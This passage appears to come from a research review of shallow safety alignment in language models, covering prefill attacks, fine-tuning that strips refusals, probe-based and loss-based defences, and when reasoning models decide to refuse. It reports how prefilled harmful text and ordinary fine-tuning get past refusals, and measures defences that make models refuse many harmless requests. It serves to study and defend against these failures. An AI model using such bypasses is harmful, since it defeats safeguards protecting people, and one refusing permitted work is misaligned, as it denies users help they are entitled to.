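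These results are consistent with the finding that alignment is shallow. If a chat model behaves much like its base model late in a response, it should continue whatever came last, harmful or not. But the results count against the idea, suggested by the word "shallow", that protecting a longer opening would solve the problem.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if no refusal keyword appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that has already apologised at length might return to explaining why it is refusing without repeating any of those keywords, and the attack would still count as successful. Repeating the test with a harmless inserted span would show how often this happens.

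### Any-Depth Alignment: asking again partway through

Zhang and colleagues found that a model partway through a harmful answer will often refuse if the marker that opens the assistant's turn appears again. They used this finding to build two defences, both called Any-Depth Alignment, which don't change the model's weights.

In the first, the system pauses at regular intervals, copies the response so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9b-it by itself refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four benchmarks. With this check, it refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers had to approximate the marker through the public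 interface, and refusal rose to at least 90% at all lengths. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

The second defence needs no extra text. The system adds the marker and reads the model's internal state $h$ there, a long list of numbers. A linear probe then turns this list into a probability that the response is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

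The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from logistic regression on 600,000 labelled examples, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless responses. On held-out examples, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family tested. Probes that read the state at the last token of the response were consistently less accurate. With the probe, all the open models stopped nearly 100% of harmful prefills, including the longest, which were 2,500 tokens. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is.

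Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an innate sense of harm that stays available throughout the response. A simpler reading of the first defence is that it works because the new marker makes the harmful text a finished message and puts the model back at the first token of a turn, where refusal training has its main effect. The defence doesn't show that the model was close to stopping in the unmodified response.

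The probe could score well by detecting one model's style. The same fine-tuned GPT model wrote the harmful training examples and the test prefills, while the harmless training examples came from public collections of conversations. Two results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The probe also worked when a harmful request was disguised and the tested model wrote the harmful text itself, reducing the average attack success rate on Gemma-2-9b-it from 76.5% to 2.0%. When Yang, Zhao and Li repeated the 500-token test with answers from a different model, no more than 8.9% of attacks got past the probe on any model or benchmark.

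Harmful content of this kind is fairly easy to detect even without a probe. Granite Guardian, a separate IBM classifier that reads only the text, caught 95.6% to 99.6% of the same 500-token prefills, compared with 99.7% to 100% for the Gemma probe. The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute, since a separate classifier has to process the whole response again.

### How often the checks stop harmless answers

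On seven ordinary benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report that the probe flagged at most 1.8% of Gemma-2-9b-it's responses, and the short continuation at most 0.6%. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probe flagged 0.4% and the short continuation 6.2%. Gemma by itself refused 14.0% of those requests. The defence's rates are lower only because they count alarms from the checks and leave out the model's own refusals, which still happen. Users would therefore see an over-refusal rate of at least 14.0%.

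Yang, Zhao and Li found much higher rates on other models. The table shows the share of XSTest requests that each system refused, first according to WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and then according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | No defence | Short continuation | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
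| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |

Whether the Gemma probe's result is a serious problem or a minor one depends on the choice of judge. This may be because false alarms cut harmless answers short and the two judges disagree on whether the remaining fragments are refusals. The results on mathematics suggest that such interruptions do occur. With the probe running, accuracy on 100 harmless school word problems fell from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 94% to 85% for Gemma, but did not change for Llama. Zhang and colleagues had released a probe for Llama, but Yang, Zhao and Li had to train those for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 with the original code, so the higher rates may partly reflect less suitable settings.

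Frequent checks make small error rates matter more. If a probe raised a false alarm on 0.5% of checks and its errors were independent, checking every 25 tokens would stop about 10% of harmless 500-token answers and 39% of harmless 2,500-token answers. Real errors are not independent, because successive checks read mostly the same text, but a probe's accuracy on single examples is still a poor guide to how many long, harmless answers it will stop.

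Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops the response, and the probe needs access to internal states, which commercial interfaces usually hide. More fundamentally, anyone running an open-weight model can switch the checks off. The defence is therefore useful mainly where a provider controls the system. Such a provider could also refuse all prefills, but the defence would still be useful against harmful answers that the model begins by itself.

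### What the model represents while it continues

A model could continue a harmful answer because it no longer represents the harm, or because its representation of the harm no longer affects the next token. Kwon trained a probe on the model's state at the end of the request, before the response begins. Across four small models, the average harm score for requests the models went on to answer was between 0.91 and 0.98, about the same as for requests they refused without a prefill. A prefill cannot change this score, because a transformer computes its states for the request from the request alone. But the score was high to begin with, so mistaking the requests for harmless ones does not explain why the models complied.

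To test how the prefill continues to affect the response, Kwon blocked attention from roughly the first nine response tokens to the prefill and, for comparison, blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the text. The table gives the share of continuations with harmful procedural content.

| Qwen2.5 model | Nothing blocked | Prefill blocked | Same amount blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
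| 1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Base models have no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress, yet they depend on it in the same way as chat models. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary next-token prediction, in which the model continues the text it has, rather than by disabling a safety mechanism. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account of why harmful text persists. Safety training did make a difference once the prefill had less influence. With the prefill blocked, the chat model refused 24% of the time, up from 3%, and it moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

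Yang, Zhao and Li followed the internal signals along the prefill itself. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the words the model goes on to write. This gave them directions in the internal state for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and for words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They expressed each reading as

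$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $c$ measures how closely the state points in the chosen direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure over 500 harmless conversations. A reading of zero is therefore normal for a harmless conversation. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on, but not equally. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to about the harmless level, while the harm signal was still above it and remained detectable as the model wrote.

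The three studies measure the signal of harm in different places, so their results don't conflict. Kwon's measures it at the request, where the model's state can't change as the response grows, so the signal stays constant. Yang, Zhao and Li's measures it at the tokens of the response, where the model is mostly preparing the next word, and the signal weakens. Zhang and colleagues' measures it at a newly added marker, where the model has to prepare a fresh reply to everything before it. A longer harmful text gives the model more evidence there, so the signal becomes clearer with length.

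A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Kwon offers some evidence that the model does use it. With a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm score predicted only moderately well which ones it would refuse. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

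Yang, Zhao and Li also built a defence that records the harm and refusal readings just before the prefill, then pushes the refusal reading back up whenever it falls below a target based on both. After 500 harmful tokens, the defence reduced the attack success rate to at most 2.5% on three of the models and at most 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. The harm reading was useful for deciding how much refusal to restore. When they left it out of the target, attacks on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded between 9.0% and 23.9% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.0% for the full method.

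As a control, Yang, Zhao and Li made the same kind of correction in random directions. On three of the models, more than half of the 500-token attacks still succeeded, so the choice of direction mattered there. On Gemma 4, random corrections reduced the success rate from 92.3% to 0.3%, compared with 0.0% for the full method. Disturbing that model's internal state was enough to stop the harmful continuation, so the defence's success is not evidence that a lost refusal signal had caused the continuation.

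## How later fine-tuning removes refusals from the opening tokens

A prefill bypasses a model's refusal without changing its weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model may then comply even when it begins its own response. Companies routinely fine-tune aligned models for tasks such as summarising conversations or writing database queries, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The usual supervised loss measures only how well the model fits the new data and has no term for preserving refusals.

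Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, the benchmark of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. A version with 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%. The training was fairly destructive, since the first model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

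Gentler fine-tuning weakens refusals less. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, although 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), using LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model on harmless news classification raised its attack success rate on another benchmark, HarmBench, only from 7.0% to 8.0%. The learning rate and the starting model also matter. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a weakly aligned Mistral model lost much of its safety even at a low learning rate.

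### Loss, gradient and divergence at each position

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers. At each token position in the training answers, they measured the supervised loss and the size of its gradient. They also measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model at each position in the fine-tuned model's own responses to test requests. All three quantities were largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

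Shallow alignment would produce this pattern, because unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients during fine-tuning. The chat model gives very low probabilities to the first words of a harmful answer, but much higher ones to later words once the answer is under way. The largest gradients therefore come from the opening tokens, where safety training had made its main change.

With harmless data, the gradients are also largest at the opening, but for a different reason. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with set phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task-specific examples often start directly with the answer. The model therefore gives the examples' opening tokens low probability, which makes the first updates large. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also disturb the refusals the model would write at the same positions.

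Most of the rise in the attack success rate came in the first ten steps of fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. When the model was fine-tuned on conversation summaries, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. For database queries, it was 13.6% and 14.9%. In another set of runs, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps kept the final rate at 3.8% for summaries and 3.3% for queries, compared with 23.4% and 15.4% without this warm-up, and did not hurt task performance. Warm-up did not help when the fine-tuning data was harmful, and the rate still reached 89.4%.

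Guo and colleagues explain the damage by layers of the network instead of positions in the response. They translated the model's internal states at the first response position into words, layer by layer. After fine-tuning on harmless data, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that open a compliant answer gained more. Copying the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. This is almost automatic, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that state. The explanation is compatible with that of Qi and colleagues, since a change in the late layers can alter the opening tokens.

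When Guo and colleagues started the response with a refusal prefix such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one with about 10,000. Ten new safety examples brought the rate back to 0% without a prefix. The researchers conclude that the model still has its safety-related representations. The prefix result alone can't establish this, because base models with no safety training also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

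### A separate constraint for each position

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the opening, then holding the opening in place should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that compares each token's probability with its probability under the original aligned model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\big(\beta_t \log R_t\big), \qquad R_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

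The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. Differentiating gives the ordinary supervised gradient at each position, multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t \log R_t) = \frac{2}{1 + R_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so $R_t = 1$ and every weight is 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, its weight shrinks, at a speed that depends on $\beta_t$:

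| Growth in the token's probability | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

For very small $\beta_t$, the loss at a position is the ordinary loss plus a constant, so training there is unconstrained. For very large $\beta_t$, it approaches $2\max(-\log R_t, 0)$, which is zero unless the token has become less likely than it was under the aligned model, so raising a token's probability above that level doesn't reduce the loss. If every token in the vocabulary can occur at that position in the data, the loss reaches zero only if the model keeps the aligned model's distribution exactly, because one token's probability can't rise unless another's falls. Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning objective in which $\beta_t$ is the weight of the KL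 penalty at position $t$, so the penalty can protect chosen positions.

They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 at the first token, 2 at the second to fifth, and 0.1 from the sixth onwards, and used the ten-step warm-up. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
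| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint reduced accuracy most clearly on the word problems. The model scored 25.5% on them before fine-tuning, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning. It added very little safety, because ordinary fine-tuning on this task hardly made the model less safe. A Gemma model lost no accuracy on the same problems (63.6% with the constraint and 63.3% without).

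Warm-up is necessary because all the weights start at 1, so a few full-sized steps can break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. Without warm-up, the rate after harmful fine-tuning was 29.1%. For the summaries, warm-up provides all of the benefit, since the constraint alone left the rate at 23.1%.

### What this shows about early and late tokens

The divergence measurements show only that the opening changes while refusals disappear. Constraining the opening tests whether the attack depends on that change. With the constraint at the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, harmful fine-tuning still produced an attack success rate of 86.2%. Strengthening the constraint on only the first five tokens reduced this to 4.6%, so in this model the attack depended on changing the opening. Applying the strongest setting at every position reduced the rate slightly further, to 0.5%, but accuracy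 on word problems fell to just 2.1%.

The experiment does not show that the later tokens stayed safe. The constraint barely restrained them, and fine-tuning still trained the model to continue harmful answers. Because the model began its own responses in the test, a preserved refusal at the start would hide any damage to later tokens. The original model already continued many harmful answers that someone else had started, and nothing in the new loss would train it to stop. The constraint may still have protected the later tokens indirectly, because smaller updates from the opening tokens also mean smaller changes to the weights that all positions share.

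Fine-tuning can also change later tokens. In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), models that had undergone one kind of harmful fine-tuning still produced unsafe content about half the time after being given a refusal opening of up to 50 tokens. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found the same weakness when the model wrote its own opening. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 coding model on harmful examples and grouped 110 test requests by how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. Where that probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 of 68 responses opened with a refusal and then turned harmful, as did 22 of 32 where it was above 0.9.

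Their defence, SafeHold, adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss, both computed on eight harmful requests that the provider keeps for this purpose. One is the KL divergence from the aligned model at the first response position. The other is the ordinary supervised loss on a fixed two-sentence refusal. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests:

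| Terms added to the loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First position held to the aligned model | 71.9% |
| First position held, plus the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal only | 43.3% |
| First position held, plus the whole refusal | 23.1% |

Training on the whole refusal rather than only its first token lowered the attack success rate for every model on every benchmark. The sizes of the differences are less certain, because each setting had only one training run and the results changed erratically with the weight on each term. For one model, halving the weight on the refusal raised the attack success rate from 34.8% to 69.7%, and doubling the weight raised it to 59.2%.

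Holding the first position had much less effect here than the constraint used by Qi and colleagues. Their constraint weakens the training examples' push towards a harmful opening, while SafeHold leaves that push at full strength and opposes it with separate examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that some malicious fine-tuning data can bypass defences that act only on the first response tokens.

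### Constraining chosen tokens wherever they occur

Protecting fixed positions also has a cost, because the opening of a harmless example may contain something the model needs to learn. When Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, left the first five tokens of every response out of the loss, safety improved but task performance fell. They also found that some later tokens had moved towards the predictions of a model fine-tuned on harmful data. Their alternative scores every token in the training data by

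$$s_t = \log \pi_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the first model has learned from harmful examples and the second from good examples of the task. It then drops the 10% of tokens with the highest scores from the loss, wherever they are. On a Llama 3 model, GPT-4o preferred the resulting responses to those from ordinary fine-tuning in 87.5% of comparisons on harmful requests and 68.4% on the task itself. These are preferences between responses, so they don't give the rate at which the model refused.

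Wang, Shi and colleagues keep all the training tokens and protect a small part of the vocabulary. To find it, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond safely to harmful requests, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of its base model at every position. The score of a vocabulary token $v$ is the average difference:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

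The 50 tokens with the highest scores become the safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but".

They tested these tokens by intervening on Qwen2.5-7B as it generated text. Adding 5 to the logits of the safety tokens reduced the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens left it at 35.0%. Forbidding the safety tokens raised it only to 41.5%. Promoting these tokens is therefore a powerful way to cause a refusal, but the small effect of forbidding them gives little support to the researchers' claim that safe behaviour strongly depends on them.

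Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty during fine-tuning that covers only the safety tokens and applies at every position of the response. The target is the aligned model's distribution over these tokens, multiplied by the scores $d(v)$ and rescaled, so it puts even more weight on the most distinctive safety tokens than the aligned model does.

Harmful training examples create a difficulty for this penalty. The frozen aligned model has to read the harmful answer up to each position, and its own preference for refusal words may weaken as it reads. PACT therefore runs it a second time on the response without the request, and mixes the two sets of logits:

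$$z_t = (1-c_t)\,z_t^{\text{full}} + c_t\,z_t^{\text{response only}}$$

The coefficient $c_t$ grows when the model being trained spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which the researchers take as a sign of uncertainty about refusing. The coefficient stays at full strength for the first several positions and then decays.

The main tests used data for an ordinary task with 10% harmful examples mixed in. For GSM8K, the table gives attack success on HarmBench, then accuracy on the word problems. "Opening constrained" is the method of Qi and colleagues.

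| Model | Ordinary loss | Opening constrained | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% / 81.7% | 80.0% / 56.0% | 29.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% / 75.6% | 78.5% / 77.6% | 0.0% / 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% / 46.4% | 34.5% / 43.7% | 4.0% / 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% / 75.7% | 42.5% / 78.6% | 14.5% / 79.8% |

The opening constraint did far worse than in its original test, possibly because training ran for thousands of steps instead of a few dozen. The constraint shrinks the gradient at the opening but never to zero, so small changes can accumulate. The attack success rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. For the Qwen model with the opening constrained, it was 80.0% on HarmBench but 10.9% on StrongREJECT.

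PACT's gains come less from the choice of tokens than its title suggests. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced the rate to 69.0%, weighting them reduced it to 51.5%, and adding the response-only reading reduced it to 10.5%. That reading acts mainly near the start of the response, and keeping it at full strength beyond about the eighth token made little difference. A method that constrains tokens at every position may therefore work largely by protecting the opening. Wang, Shi and colleagues did not test whether their models refuse after a harmful beginning.

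### Defences for models that anyone can retrain

All these methods require the provider to control the fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it with the ordinary loss, so some researchers try to build resistance into the weights before release. One approach simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. *Fool's Gold* (2026) summarises evaluations in which adapted fine-tuning attacks defeated such defences, and warns that durability tests are misleading unless researchers design new attacks for each defended model.

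*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that defences built to survive fine-tuning can also fail without further training, including when someone starts the answer for the model (a prefill). In the fuller results in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), most of the increase in attack success came from a different test, which alters the model's weights directly. Prefilling added at most nine percentage points for the defended 8-billion-parameter models. It added only four to seven points for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although that model usually complied after a short prefill in the tests by Yang, Zhao and Li. The small increase may therefore reflect a weak prefill or a stricter judge more than the strength of the defences.

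## When reasoning models settle on refusing or complying

An ordinary chat model has to refuse or comply in the first words of its reply. A reasoning model first writes thinking tokens, sometimes thousands, between two special markers, and then starts its answer. It could therefore settle on refusing or complying at the start of its thinking, partway through, or at the marker that ends it.

### The hope behind deliberative alignment

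OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why chat models make safety mistakes. They have to respond without time to reason through borderline requests, and they have to infer the rules from labelled examples instead of learning them directly. OpenAI therefore taught a reasoning model the text of the rules and trained it to reason about them before answering.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, collected the model's thinking and answers, and then deleted the rules from the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that was given the rules. The resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models and also refused fewer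 harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its thinking, so the comparison doesn't show how much the thinking contributed.

Deliberative alignment works less well when small models copy the reasoning of larger ones. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason the same way but kept some unsafe behaviour from before this training. Their unsafe responses had a lower average per-token KL divergence from the original model than their safe ones. Safety also varied between samples. For many requests where a single response was unsafe, more than half of eight responses were safe.

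### Predicting the outcome from the first thinking token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how early one can tell whether a reasoning model will refuse. They gave each of four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) 2,500 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which looked suspicious. They counted a response as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers classified it as one. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the model's final-layer state at the first thinking token.

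Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95, and 0.90 to 0.97 when harmful and harmless requests were pooled. For yes-or-no predictions, its balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliances equally, was 76% to 88%.

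The first word was almost useless for predicting whether the model would refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) suggests this is because the last layers of a reasoning model strongly favour an affirmative opening such as "Okay", whether or not the model goes on to refuse. Chat models differ in that the first words of a response nearly always reveal a refusal. Ri and colleagues found the signal in the reasoning model's internal state, where it was weak over most of the request and rose sharply near the end.

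The thinking can influence the outcome even when a probe predicts it well at the first token. The researchers sampled one response per request for this test, so the probe mainly had to tell requests apart. Suppose that 90 of 100 requests each have a fixed outcome, while the other ten are equally likely to end in refusal or compliance, depending on the thinking. Someone who knew only the requests could still predict 95% of outcomes correctly on average.

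While a model is still thinking, a probe can also predict whether its answer will be safe. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained one on internal states at the ends of sentences. After 20 sentences, it could predict the safety of an answer written up to 50 sentences later. It did better than people and language models who read the thinking. For one small model, the probe's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano and 27 for random guessing. Readers made mistakes because a model would sometimes write that a request was illegal and then help anyway.

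### How much the later thinking changes

To test the influence of the thinking more directly, Ri and colleagues sampled eight thinking traces per request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then collected eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of these answers that refuse, the continuation variance is

$$4q(1-q)$$

averaged over traces. It is zero when all eight answers agree and one when they split evenly. If seven of eight refuse, it is 0.44. Pure coin flips would give 0.875 on average, because eight samples seldom split exactly in half. With only the first 20% of the thinking in place, the average was already below 0.2 in every model.

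The researchers conclude that the later thinking mostly follows a direction set near the beginning. How well the measurement supports this depends on what happens after the cut. If the model finishes its thinking before it answers, agreement means that the rest of the thinking rarely changes the answer. If it has to answer at once, as in the researchers' separate test of shorter thinking budgets, agreement means only that the thinking so far settles an immediate answer, which further thinking could still change.

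Another test measured how much apparent changes of mind during the thinking shifted the final answer. Three language models labelled each sentence of the thinking as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. For each change, the researchers generated 100 final answers from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after. For example, if 40 answers are refusals before a sentence that raises a concern and 70 are refusals after it, the refusal rate has shifted by 0.30 in the direction the sentence suggests.

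Most changes (71% to 92%, depending on the model) made no statistically significant difference to the outcome, and about 74% came when at least 95 of the 100 answers already agreed. Of the changes that did make a difference, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation seems to occur in these models, but it is rare.

Turning on thinking also didn't make the models better at telling harmful from harmless requests. The researchers compared 32 responses with thinking and 32 without it for each request. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of requests. Where it changed, Qwen, Olmo and Phi generally complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little.

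One possible reason models drift towards compliance is that they dismiss risks too quickly. According to *When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026), when a model assesses a request in its reasoning trace but treats the decision as straightforward, it reaches the right outcome for 97% of harmless requests but only 61% of harmful ones.

### Defences that act on the thinking

Several defences try to make models deliberate more about safety. SafePath inserts a short reminder at the start of the thinking. STAR-1 fine-tunes on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules, and RAPO adds reinforcement learning that rewards an amount of safety reasoning suited to the risk. In the tests by Ri and colleagues, the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate were:

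| Model | No defence | SafePath | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 41.0% / 45.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 39.2% / 49.8% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 71.7% / 14.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

The researchers tried nine defences on each of the four models, and none of the 36 combinations lowered both rates. Some defences still did more than make a model refuse more often overall. Without a defence, Qwen refused 13% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. With RAPO, it refused 65% and 35%, so the gap grew from 7 to 30 percentage points. A lower threshold for refusing would widen the gap somewhat by itself, but probably not by that much.

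The rates are high partly because the researchers chose difficult requests. GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers used deliberative alignment, refused 58.1% of harmless requests in a set built to provoke refusals, but 7.9% of those in XSTest. OpenAI used XSTest to show that o1 had improved on both measures, so the two results may differ mainly because one test is harder.

Inserted reminders also reduced the models' already limited deliberation. In Olmo, all three reminder methods cut changes of direction by more than 60%, including those that affected the outcome. A reminder may still be an easy way to prevent harm. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that a brief reminder is needed only in the first few steps of thinking, which fits the evidence that the outcome is often settled early.

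Two other approaches report better results. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model to make the safety decision before the thinking starts. On a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, it beat the alternatives in every model tested, although some over-refusal remained. Its harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful ones than those used by Ri and colleagues. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) keeps the decision in the thinking and uses reinforcement learning on harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests, with a reward that discourages over-refusal. It reports reasoning that adapts to the request. Ri and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it would do better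 on their harder requests. (Training models to recover from flawed reasoning is a separate approach.)

### A refusal signal that drops at the end

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a change at the end of some models' thinking, which would be unexpected if the outcome had settled early. They trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat answers, using the model's internal state at the last token of each example. They applied the probe at every position in the thinking and called its output the refusal score.

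In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose during the thinking and levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the fixed text that closes the thinking, and the model complied. Well-aligned models, including Qwen3 and Phi models, showed little or no such drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

The researchers traced the drop to a small share of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before that, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 had rates of about 32% on the JailbreakBench requests. Switching off heads gives better evidence than a probe alone because it changes the model's behaviour. But the altered models may also refuse more harmless requests, and the researchers acknowledge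 that switching off heads can damage other abilities.

They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced the attack success rate on JailbreakBench to between 3% and 5%, compared with 1% to 2.5% for fine-tuning on all 40,000. These models apparently needed fairly little training to act on what their internal states already contained.

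It is less certain that the high score before the drop represents an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refused harmful requests and harmless chat, so it could be accurate just by detecting harmful subjects. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), which puts a medical model's internal states into words, suggests that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate events. Concern about safety appeared in 11 of 14 cases while the model was still reading a request that it later refused, and in none of 20 harmless cases. An inclination to refuse mostly appeared only once the model began to write. When the model complied with a harmful request, the same concerns appeared, but an inclination to refuse never did. The sample is small, but in Kwon's tests, prefilled chat models likewise complied with requests that their internal states marked as harmful.

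### Changing the thinking and watching the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) went beyond probes in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by testing whether different thinking leads to different outcomes for the same request. They sampled five thinking traces for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each complete trace, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If all the answers after one trace score 0 and all those after another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both traces but zero within each, so the thinking accounts for all the variation.

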